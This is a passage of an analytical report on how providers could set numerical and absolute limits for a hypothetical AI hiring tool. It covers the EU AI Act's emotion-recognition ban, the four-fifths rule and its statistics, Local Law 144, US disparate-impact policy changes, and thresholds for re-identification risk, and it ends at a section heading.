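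Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). However, the ban on abuse material allows a defence under national law for people with a legal right to handle it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes.

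### Applying the emotion ban to the invented tool

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main grounds. The first is that the science is weak, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that employers and schools hold power over the people they would monitor. Under the proportionality test, the first ground concerns suitability and the second mostly concerns balance. Better technology could weaken the first ground without affecting the second.

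The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices treat recruitment as part of the workplace, so the ban covers applicants. They also limit it to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The ban's own wording does not mention biometric data, but the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does. On the Commission's reading, the result for the invented tool depends on what data it uses:

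| Possible feature of the invented tool | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| Scores nervousness from the applicant's face on video | Yes |
| Infers stress from the rhythm of typing in the chat | Yes |
| Infers frustration from the words typed in the chat | No |
| Notes that the applicant is smiling, without inferring a mood | No |
| Detects that the applicant is tired | No, because the Act does not class fatigue as an emotion |

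An applicant whom the tool marks down as "frustrated" loses the same chance of a job whether it relied on her typing rhythm or her words. The biometric test is easy to apply because an inspector can see what data goes in, but it corresponds only loosely to the harm. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a provider that infers emotions from text takes a legal risk. It could avoid that risk by adopting its own broader absolute limit that also covers text.

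The exception won't help the provider, because a hiring tool has no medical purpose and the Commission reads "safety" too narrowly to cover general monitoring of stress at work.

### Whether risks to rights can be managed like safety risks

Where Article 5 doesn't apply, a high-risk system falls under Article 9, and its provider must judge that the residual risk to rights is acceptable. The legal scholar Karen Yeung has criticised this approach in work with different co-authors. Gasiola and colleagues report that in 2022 she and Lee Bygrave described fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If a right is a boundary, it sounds odd to ask how often a company may acceptably cross it, rather than whether the company has crossed it.

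With Smuha, she also objects to the institutions. They trace the Act's design to plans to regulate AI systems much like toys or fertilisers, although AI systems operate in complex social settings. They argue that the Act leaves critical tasks to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* similarly argues that moving away from the GDPR's rights-based approach weakens human rights protection.

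Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, observe that risk reduction has to stop somewhere. Writing about the drafts of the Act, they mainly criticise the Commission's proposal to reduce risks "as far as possible". EU rules on medical devices already used that phrase, and in 2010 the Commission objected to letting manufacturers consider cost. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a rule that excludes cost encourages companies to hide how they decide.

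They would have providers ask what is reasonable, as courts do in negligence cases, by considering how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what a precaution costs, and how much the precaution makes the activity less useful. A speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths but make cars nearly useless. A hiring tool that reduces bias has social value, and excessive costs could keep it off the market. They don't want cost and risk to count equally, though. They favour precaution when there is uncertainty and suggest ALARP as a compromise. On their account, a system may still be unacceptable after every reasonable precaution if the remaining risk is too high for its benefits.

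Suppose the invented tool still reveals 3 pregnancies in every 100,000 interviews, and another filter would prevent one of them at a cost of £400,000. Under ALARP, the provider could probably decline to add the filter. Someone who regards privacy as a boundary would say that each of the three women has been wronged, and that the price of the filter doesn't justify it. Most of the people who gain from cheaper hiring are also not the people whose privacy the tool invades.

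Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, defends risk management on different grounds. If providers acted only after a violation, people would be left with remedies, whereas risk management lets providers address a danger before it causes harm. Someone who sees rights as boundaries can accept this, because they can look for likely violations in advance without calling any of them acceptable.

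The Charter's structure supports Fraser and Bello y Villarino's position on qualified rights, because it allows other interests to be weighed against those rights. It doesn't allow this for the essence of a right, and Article 5 doesn't allow a provider to do it for the practices listed there. Even for qualified rights, the proportionality test requires considering less intrusive alternatives before any balancing, so a provider that goes straight to cost-benefit analysis has skipped a step.

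The two sides disagree less than they seem to about who should decide. Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, and that standards bodies may lack the legitimacy to make these judgments. They want regulators and affected groups to be involved. Smuha and Yeung's complaint about redress is still valid because, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the Act provides no free-standing review in which a system that passes its technical audit can be rejected for violating an individual right. Negligence law, on which the reasonableness approach is modelled, at least lets the injured person bring a claim before a judge.

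### Absolute limits when a violation is only probable

An absolute limit is simple to apply when a provider knows what its system will do, but usually the provider knows only the probability of a violation. If any chance of a violation triggered the ban, the provider could never run the invented tool, because it can never rule out a leak. The limit therefore needs a probability above which the ban applies.

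In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed a problem with applying absolute moral rules under uncertainty. They imagined a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop the skier is to shoot, and nobody can be sure whether the skier is innocent. Suppose an absolute rule against killing the innocent permits the shot if the probability of innocence is low enough. With two such skiers on separate slopes, the rule may permit each shot by itself, even though the chance that at least one skier is innocent is too high for it to permit both.

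The same thing happens with interviews. Suppose the provider's rule forbids any act with more than a 1% chance of exposing a pregnancy, and each interview independently has a 0.6% chance of exposing one.

- One interview has a 0.6% chance, so the rule permits it.
- Two interviews have a chance of 1 − 0.994² ≈ 1.2%, so the rule forbids the pair.
- A hundred interviews have a chance of 1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

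The rule permits each interview on its own but forbids any two together. Lowering the 1% cutoff only changes how many interviews it takes to exceed it. The provider could let the cutoff rise with the tool's benefit, but it would then be weighing violations against benefits again, which an absolute limit was meant to prevent. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer made a similar argument against every view that puts one value ahead of another no matter how much of the second is at stake.

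Companies can exploit this problem by choosing what to count as one act. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the chance of harm in a single interaction may be tiny while the chance of some harm during a year is high. They call it "risk hacking" when a provider picks whichever definition suits it, and they recommend requiring estimates under several definitions. Their own account has the same problem. They hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose, but that a "very low" probability of such harm may justify regulating the system instead of banning it. They give no figure for "very low" and do not say whether it applies per interview or per year.

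One reply, made by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch in 2008, is that the limit should apply to each person separately. Each skier has a complaint if the risk to that skier is too high, but on their view nobody has a complaint about the combined risk. HSE's upper limit likewise caps the yearly risk to any one individual. For the invented tool, the provider would cap each applicant's chance of exposure over a year, counting all her interviews with every employer that uses the tool. If she had a hundred interviews, her risk would be 45%, clearly over the limit. The reply therefore deals with repeated risks to one person, but it has the uncomfortable consequence of allowing many violations when many people are exposed. If a million applicants each face a 1% risk, the provider can expect 10,000 violations without exceeding the limit for anyone.

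Another reply is that permitting each act while forbidding both together is not contradictory. A driver, for example, may be allowed either of two glasses of wine but not both. That is true, but the provider still needs a rule for deciding which interviews to cancel, and the original limit doesn't supply one.

Sergio Tenenbaum argued in 2017 that moral rules of this kind govern what people intentionally do, and that we should not extend them to risky acts by multiplying wrongness by probability. This distinction fits products well. A provider that builds a pregnancy detector intends the inference, whereas one whose summaries occasionally reveal a pregnancy despite its precautions has created a risk, for which it can set a numerical threshold. But a company could misuse the distinction by describing a predictable violation as an unintended side effect. A provider that knows its summaries reveal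 pregnancies every week, and could easily prevent this, can hardly claim that it is only running a risk.

### Writing an absolute limit that someone can check

"The tool will never reveal a pregnancy" is a bad requirement, because no finite number of clean test interviews can establish it. The provider does better to ban a function, since an inspector can look for a function in the design. For emotions and pregnancy, the provider of the invented tool could write:

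1. The tool accepts only typed text, and does not record audio, video or the timing of keystrokes. An inspector can check this in the interface and the data logs.
2. No instruction, label or score in the tool asks for an applicant's emotional state, health or pregnancy. An inspector can search the code and the instructions given to the language model.
3. The recruiter's summary has fixed fields for skills, qualifications and availability, with a set list of permitted entries and no free text. An inspector can try to insert "seems anxious" or "is expecting a baby" and see whether the tool rejects it.
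4. The provider may not release a version that breaks any of these rules, whatever its commercial value. An inspector can compare each release with the rules.

The third rule matters most for a tool built on a language model. Such a model can infer that someone is anxious even if no component was designed to do so, and a free-text summary could pass that inference on to the recruiter. Fixed fields prevent this, but they also remove useful information, such as an applicant's explanation of an unusual career.

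Even fixed fields don't stop the model from using what it has inferred. The score could fall whenever an applicant mentions looking for a nursery, although the word "pregnant" appears nowhere in the tool. The provider would have to test for this by changing such details in otherwise identical interviews and comparing the scores, because an inspector would not find it by reading the design. The provider would also need a numerical threshold for the difference in scores.

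The new ban on intimate images deals with a similar problem. An inspector can identify the forbidden function of an app built to undress people in photographs, but a general image generator may produce the same pictures without its developer intending it. The provisional deal therefore covered systems that companies sell for this purpose or without reasonable safety measures, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). An inspector can check whether those measures exist, but someone still has to decide how effective they must be to count as reasonable.

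## Setting a disparity threshold for discrimination

Discrimination is the easiest of the four harms to count. A disparity threshold limits how far a tool's selection rates may differ between groups. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 to help decide which employers to examine more closely. Developers of AI systems have since used it to test whether a system is fair, which is a broader purpose than it was designed for.

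### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled on a power company's requirement that workers have a high school education or pass an intelligence test. Both criteria excluded Black applicants more often than white ones and had little to do with the job. The court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, prohibits such requirements even if the employer doesn't mean to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact.

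The ruling left open how large a difference has to be before it matters. According to Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005), the figure of 80% came from a California advisory committee in the early 1970s, as a compromise between members who wanted 70% and members who wanted 90%. In 1978 four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), put it in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The calculation uses the impact ratio:

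impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Under the guidelines (EEOC, 1978), the agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact. EEOC's *Questions & Answers* gives an example in which an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratios of the last three rates to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75, so only the American Indian rate indicates adverse impact.

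According to the same document, the rule does not mean that the agencies will tolerate up to 20% discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 only gives them a reason to ask for more information. Under the guidelines, the employer should then produce a validation study, with evidence that the selection method predicts or reflects job performance. An employer with good evidence can keep using a method that fails the four-fifths rule.

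A ratio above 0.8 doesn't rule out adverse impact either. The agencies give the example of an employer that rejects everyone with an arrest record, which would exclude 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates would be 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the figures come from a large national sample and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

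The agencies normally calculate the ratio for the whole hiring process first, and examine individual stages only if the whole process fails. The hypothetical hiring tool could therefore shortlist few women without attracting their attention, provided recruiters later hired enough of those women to make up for it. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled that an acceptable overall result is not a legal defence for a discriminatory stage. About 54% of Black candidates had passed a written test, against 80% of white candidates, and the state had then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white candidates. The court held that those promotions did not help the people the test had eliminated.

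### Ratios and significance tests

Suppose the invented tool ranks the CVs of 1,000 men and 1,000 women and shortlists 300 of the men and 250 of the women. The impact ratio is 25% ÷ 30% = 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. A significance test asks a different question, namely how often chance alone would produce a gap this large if the tool treated both sexes alike. The usual statistic is:

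z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, p is the overall rate (27.5%), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants. Dividing the gap of 0.05 by 0.020 gives a z of about 2.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 1.2% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant if that figure is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96. So the tool passes the four-fifths rule even though the gap is probably real.

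Now suppose a small employer uses the tool for one vacancy, and it shortlists 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women. The ratio is 0.67, a clear failure, but z is only 0.73, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. If the tool had chosen one more woman and one fewer man, the rates would have been equal.

Small batches produce many false alarms of this kind. If an unbiased tool gave every applicant a 25% chance of selection, one sex's selection rate would fall below four-fifths of the other's in about 65% of batches of this size. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the selection rate from the earlier example, that would happen in about 0.2% of batches.

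The agencies knew this and chose the ratio anyway. Their *Questions & Answers* explains that when an employer selects few people, even a large real difference will probably not reach significance, so a significance test would miss real discrimination. They also wanted a measure that was easy to calculate. When the numbers are small, they look for other evidence, such as selection rates over a longer period, and they don't act if hiring one person from the other group instead would reverse which group had the higher selection rate.

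An AI tool with many customers has the opposite problem. If it shortlists 30% of 100,000 men and 29% of 100,000 women, z is 4.9, so the difference is highly statistically significant even though the ratio is 0.97. Given enough applicants, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. The guidelines address this by requiring that differences too small to fail the four-fifths rule be significant "in both statistical and practical terms", but they don't define practical significance. A provider that wants to fix its threshold before testing has to define it.

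### Choosing what to compare

A threshold on the ratio of selection rates is lenient when a tool selects nearly everyone. Suppose the invented tool makes a basic check of each application and passes 99% of men and 80% of women. The ratio is 0.81, so the check satisfies the four-fifths rule, even though women are twenty times as likely as men to be rejected (20% compared with 1%).

The same ratio threshold is strict when a tool selects very few people. If it shortlists 100 of 10,000 men for a senior job and 75 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.75 and the tool fails. Yet the difference in rates is only a quarter of a percentage point and is not quite statistically significant (z = 1.9). The basic check rejects 190 more women than men in every 1,000 of each, while the senior shortlist rejects 25 more in every 10,000. Someone who cares about the number of people affected will use the difference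 in rates, while someone who cares about how a scarce opportunity is shared will use the ratio.

Combining applicants for different jobs can also distort the ratio. Suppose the tool shortlists half of applicants for warehouse jobs and a tenth of applicants for office jobs, regardless of sex. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the warehouse, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the office, the tool shortlists 420 men and 180 women. The combined ratio is 0.43, even though the ratio for each job is 1. Combining jobs can also hide a disparity, so the provider should calculate the ratio separately for each job, as the guidelines do.

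#### Selection rates or error rates

Many computer scientists object that selection rates ignore who is qualified, and prefer to compare error rates between groups. Suppose the employer regards 400 of the 1,000 men and 300 of the 1,000 women as qualified, and the invented tool shortlists 60% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It then shortlists 240 + 60 = 300 men and 180 + 70 = 250 women, the same numbers as before. The impact ratio is still 0.83, even though the tool rejects qualified men and women at the same rate and shortlists unqualified men and women at the same rate. Among those shortlisted, 80% of the men are qualified, against 72% of the women, so a recruiter has more reason to trust the tool when it shortlists a man.

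The provider can remove any one of these differences only by creating or enlarging another. The table leaves the treatment of men unchanged and varies the treatment of women.

| What the provider equalises | Women shortlisted | Qualified women shortlisted (men: 60%) | Unqualified women shortlisted (men: 10%) | Shortlisted women who are qualified (men: 80%) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
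| Error rates | 250 | 60% | 10% | 72% | 0.83 |
| Reliability of the shortlist | 225 | 60% | 6.4% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Selection rates | 300 | 67% | 14% | 67% | 1.00 |

Better engineering would not remove the conflict unless it made the tool perfect. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Alexandra Chouldechova started from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

f = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × h

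For each group in the hiring case, b is the share of members who are qualified, and v is the share of shortlisted members who are qualified. The tool shortlists a share h of the qualified members and a share f of the unqualified members. If b differs between two groups but v and h are the same, f must also differ, unless the tool shortlists no unqualified members. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

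The choice of measure to equalise therefore depends on how far the provider trusts the figures for b. If the employer counts women with career gaps as unqualified, the figure of 300 already includes that disputed judgment, and equal error rates only show that the tool applies it consistently. If the employer dropped that requirement and regarded 400 women as qualified, a tool with the same error rates would shortlist 300 of them and the conflict would disappear. Selection rates are a good place to start because they don't depend on anyone's definition of a qualified applicant, but they can't show whether a difference in selection has a legitimate explanation.

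#### Which groups to compare

The guidelines tell employers to compare men with women and to compare ethnic groups with each other. They don't require comparisons between combinations such as Black women and white men. *Questions & Answers* explains that a neutral procedure free of adverse impact against any race or sex is unlikely to harm a subgroup. It is easy to construct a counterexample. Suppose the invented tool's applicants include 500 people in each of four groups:

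| | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 155 of 500 (31%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| Black | 145 of 500 (29%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The ratio for women is 0.83 and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.86, so both pass. But Black women's selection rate is 0.71 of white men's, and that gap is highly significant. Comparing more groups, however, raises the chance of a false alarm and makes each group smaller. The guidelines avoid part of this problem by requiring yearly calculations only for groups that make up at least 2% of the relevant workforce. They don't cover age or disability, so a provider that relies on them alone could miss a tool that rejects nearly everyone over 60.

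### What a breach should trigger

Under US law, an employer can justify a disparity, so a ratio below 0.8 does not automatically keep a tool off the market, as it would if 0.8 were a full acceptability threshold. An automatic cutoff would be hard to manipulate, but it would also ban a test of lifting strength for a job that consists of lifting. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, an applicant first has to show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and "consistent with business necessity". The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative that would reduce the disparity.

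This search for a less discriminatory alternative suits software well. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, John Logan Koepke and colleagues point out that developers can usually build many models that predict about equally well but treat groups differently. A company that trains one model and stops has in effect picked one of these at random. Black and her colleagues argue that the law should expect companies to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one.

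Suppose version A of the invented tool counts career gaps against applicants. Its scores have a correlation of 0.40 with later job performance, and its impact ratio for women is 0.75. Version B ignores the gaps and has a correlation of 0.39 and a ratio of 0.95. Under the guidelines, an employer should use the less discriminatory of two procedures that are "substantially equally valid". Most people would say that these two versions are. If version B had a correlation of 0.25, the employer would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a better ratio, and the guidelines don't set a limit. A provider could set one in advance, for instance by committing to adopt any version that raises a failing ratio above 0.8 and lowers the correlation by no more than 0.02.

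How strict the ratio should be also depends on what happens when a tool falls below it. A demanding ratio such as 0.9 is reasonable if falling below it only requires the provider to spend a week testing other versions, but less reasonable if it takes the tool off the market.

### Limits outside the four-fifths rule

The leading European case sets no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89. The court asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could meet it, and said these figures did not appear to show such a difference. But it said a smaller gap could count if it persisted over a long period. When the case returned to Britain, a majority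 of the House of Lords found that the gap had lasted long enough to be considerable, but accepted the government's justification for the rule.

By the same figures, 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed the condition, so women were 1.4 times as likely to fail. The court did not say why it compared one pair of percentages rather than the other. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed European case law and found no consistent measure or cutoff. They think judges need this flexibility, and they recommend that developers give courts statistics rather than a verdict. A provider under the AI Act therefore has no figure to copy.

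New York City requires audits of impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has calculated impact ratios within the past year. The ratios must cover sex, ethnicity and their combinations, and the employer has to publish a summary. A ratio of 0.3 doesn't breach this law if the employer publishes it, although it might help someone bring a discrimination claim.

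For tools that give scores, the city's rules require a count of how many people in each group score above the median. This can hide a disparity among the top scorers, from whom employers hire. If 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.92. The top 200 could still be 130 men and 70 women, a ratio of 0.54.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports for only 18. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers initially decide for themselves whether their tools do. A missing report may therefore mean the employer broke the law or concluded that it didn't apply.

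The most exact numbers come from a 2022 settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department, which had accused the company of letting its algorithms steer housing advertisements away from people because of characteristics such as race and sex. Under the settlement, Meta built a system to bring the audience that saw an advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and 42% of the people who see the advertisement, the variance between the two audiences is 8 percentage points. In January 2023, the two sides agreed that by the end of that year, the variance should be at most 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing advertisements and for estimated ethnicity in 81%.

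The settlement limits both the size of a disparity and how often a larger one may occur. That suits a system that delivers huge numbers of advertisements, some to small audiences. But an advertiser could still choose an eligible audience that is mostly male, and Meta would meet the target by showing the advertisement mostly to men.

Colorado's insurance regulator used both the size of a disparity and its statistical significance in a 2023 draft rule on life insurance. An insurer would estimate applicants' ethnicity from their names and addresses, since insurers don't usually ask for it. If approval rates differed between ethnic groups by a statistically significant amount and by at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to test which of its data sources contributed to the gap. The draft had a similar 5% trigger for premiums.

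Meta's settlement and Colorado's draft don't apply to hiring, but running the earlier figures through each approach shows how much the method matters.

| Approach | Result if the invented tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women |
|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule | Ratio of 0.83, so no adverse impact on the ratio alone |
| *Seymour-Smith* | Uncertain, since "considerable" has no number |
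| Local Law 144 | The employer publishes 0.83 and may use the tool |
| Meta settlement | Women are 50% of applicants and 45.5% of the shortlist, within 10 points |
| Colorado draft | Gap of 5 points and significant, so further testing |

### The US government turns against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the executive branch, made the most direct challenge to the 1978 guidelines. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional.

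The opinion's main argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit over statistics will start making decisions by race to fix them, because nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who would have been promoted.

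The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover likely intentional discrimination, and it narrows each step of a Title VII case accordingly:

- The applicant must prove that the particular practice, and nothing else, caused the disparity.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related.
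- The applicant must prove that an alternative with less disparity would work equally well, including on cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The opinion doesn't mention the four-fifths rule but criticizes the validation study that a ratio below four-fifths triggers. It counts 34 items of documentation that the guidelines call essential for one type of study, 19 for another and 25 for a third. An employer could still calculate a ratio of 0.7 for the invented tool, but could defend the tool by saying that continuous experience is helpful in the job. Version B, with its correlation of 0.39, would probably not count as an equally effective alternative to version A.

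The worry about incentives has some force, because a provider could meet the threshold by discriminating. If the tool shortlisted 300 men and 235 women, the ratio would be 0.78, and the provider could reach 0.80 by adding five women because they are women. That would be sex discrimination, and it would leave the cause of the gap in place. The provider could instead stop counting career gaps against anyone. Where race is concerned, the opinion makes even a neutral change like this risky, because it holds that making such a change to alter the racial balance is itself intentional discrimination. Yet it also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative as grounds for suspecting intent. To follow both statements, a provider would have to adopt the alternative for some reason other than its effect on the racial balance.

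The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Applicants can bring those claims themselves, and the courts may disagree with the department.

The EEOC, which requested the opinion, plans to rescind its own version of the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to the agency, the rescission would not change how the other agencies that adopted the guidelines apply them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission went to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December. The law firm Ogletree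 Deakins points out that the agenda is a statement of intent and doesn't change the law. The four-fifths rule remains in the federal regulations until a final rule takes effect.

In January 2025, EEOC withdrew *Title VII and AI* (2023), its guidance on how adverse impact applies to automated hiring tools, and took it off its website. In July, EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the reports in which employers tell the government the race and sex of their workers. Employers may still need such data under state laws and the guidelines, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*. The guidelines allow agencies to infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no records and employs too few people from a group.

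The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also abandoned disparate-impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and push companies to make decisions based on race, as Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports. The housing department has proposed removing its disparate-impact rules entirely, according to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*.

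On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a challenge by parents to the admissions policy of four selective middle schools in Maryland. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the parents accuse the district of designing a neutral-looking policy to reduce the number of Asian American students. Lower courts dismissed the case because these students were still winning places at a higher rate than applicants as a whole. The question in the case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), is whether such parents must show a disparate impact relative to the group's share of the applicants.

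The case shows that the choice of baseline can determine whether a disparity appears. At one school, according to the complaint described by K-12 Dive, the Asian American share of seats fell from 45.6% to 31.5%. If Asian Americans had made up 30% of applicants, they would be slightly overrepresented relative to the applicant pool, even though they had lost almost a third of their earlier share. The four-fifths rule uses the applicant pool. The parents argue that using this baseline lets a government set a racial target, meet it, and avoid any inquiry into its intentions.

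The case concerns the Constitution and intentional discrimination, so it won't directly decide whether Title VII or the four-fifths rule stands. It could still affect employment law, according to Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump*. The Court will not rule before 19 January 2027, when the school district's brief is due.

### Whether to keep a number

Some critics of the four-fifths rule don't object to disparate impact itself. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen criticize computer scientists for taking the rule out of its legal context. Software packages for testing fairness compute the ratio, label it "disparate impact" and treat 0.8 as the pass mark. They leave out the significance of the gap, the employer's justification and the search for alternatives. Watkins and her colleagues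 call this epistemic trespassing, which is when experts in one field pass judgment in another. The practice has spread beyond hiring, and one proposal for the most capable general-purpose models uses a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

They are right that a ratio of 0.83 doesn't establish that the hypothetical tool is "free of disparate impact." A provider that advertises it that way has misunderstood the rule, and the figure has no legal standing outside the US. The provider still has reason to set a numerical threshold, because without one it could accept whatever gap the test produced. A threshold also lets outsiders see when the provider has lowered its standards.

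A better threshold would account for uncertainty. For the 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the observed ratio is 0.83, but its 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true ratios compatible with the data, runs from 0.72 to 0.96. For the 20 men and 20 women, it runs from 0.22 to 2.0, so the data are compatible with a tool that strongly favours either sex. A provider could require the lower end of the interval to lie above its chosen figure. It would then need enough data to show that the tool meets the threshold, whereas under the significance test a tool can pass because there is too little data to detect a disparity.

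With selection rates of 30% and 25%, the provider would need about 12,300 applicants of each sex to show that the true ratio between them is above 0.80, but only about 700 to show that it is above 0.70. A provider with many customers could collect enough data for the 0.80 threshold for common jobs. For rarer jobs, it would have to accept a lower threshold, wait for more data, or run the tool on old applications before selling it.

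For the invented tool, the provider could write the following before testing:

1. For each job type, the lower end of the 95% interval for the impact ratio must be above 0.80 for sex, for ethnicity and for each combination of the two that is large enough to test.
2. No group's rejection rate may be more than twice that of the least rejected group, which catches the check that passes 99% of men and 80% of women.
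3. If a version fails either rule, the provider may not release it until it has compared other versions and adopted any that passes and predicts job performance nearly as well, within a margin fixed in advance.
4. If no such version exists, someone outside the sales team decides whether the job justifies the remaining gap, and publishes the reasons.

Statistics can show how much data each threshold requires, but they are no reason to choose 0.80 over 0.70 or 0.90. If Biddle's account is correct, the California committee chose 0.80 as a compromise between members who wanted 0.70 and members who wanted 0.90.

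## Setting numerical thresholds for identifying people from data

Privacy intrusion as a whole has no accepted measure, but statisticians can estimate one part of it, the risk that an outsider could work out which record belongs to whom in data published without names. Medicines regulators have a numerical threshold for this risk. Computer scientists have a more rigorous definition of privacy that includes a number, but they have not agreed how large that number may be.

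### One divided by the size of the group

Suppose the provider of the invented hiring tool wants to publish interview transcripts so that outside researchers can check them for bias. It first removes names, email addresses and phone numbers. Sex, age, region and type of job remain, and although none of these identifies anyone alone, together they might. An outsider who knows that a 52-year-old woman from Leeds applied for a warehouse job can look for the records that fit her. If 8 records fit and nothing else separates them, a guess has a 1 in 8 chance of being right:

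re-identification risk = 1 ÷ number of records in the matching group

The European Medicines Agency, which publishes companies' clinical trial reports, advises the companies to judge a public release by its riskiest record. An appendix to *Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, a 2015 report from the US Institute of Medicine, explains that someone who wants to embarrass the publisher will target the record that is easiest to identify. The appendix lists 27 people by sex and year of birth, with an average re-identification risk of 0.59. Replacing the year with the decade cuts the average to 0.33, but the highest risk stays at 1 because a few people are still the only ones in the list with their sex and decade of birth.

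For that highest risk, the agency recommends a threshold of 0.09, and a company that uses another figure has to justify it. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* encourages the same threshold and equates it with a minimum cell size of 11, meaning that at least 11 patients must share each combination of details. Since 1 ÷ 11 is 0.0909, a group of 11 meets the threshold only after rounding. Both regulators use the form explained in the European Medicines Agency's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), on which companies state a target fixed in advance and then the residual risk, much as a safety engineer would.

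When the provider sorts ages into five-year bands, the smallest group in its transcripts has 8 people, so the risk is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125 and the release fails. With ten-year bands, the smallest group has 12 people, so the risk falls to 1 ÷ 12 = 0.083 and the release passes, but researchers can no longer check whether the tool's scores drop at 55.

The 9% risk is the chance that an attempt to identify someone from a record would succeed. Most records will never be subject to an attempt, so 9% is less lax than it looks beside HSE's limits on the yearly risk of death.

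### Where 0.09 comes from and how to get round it

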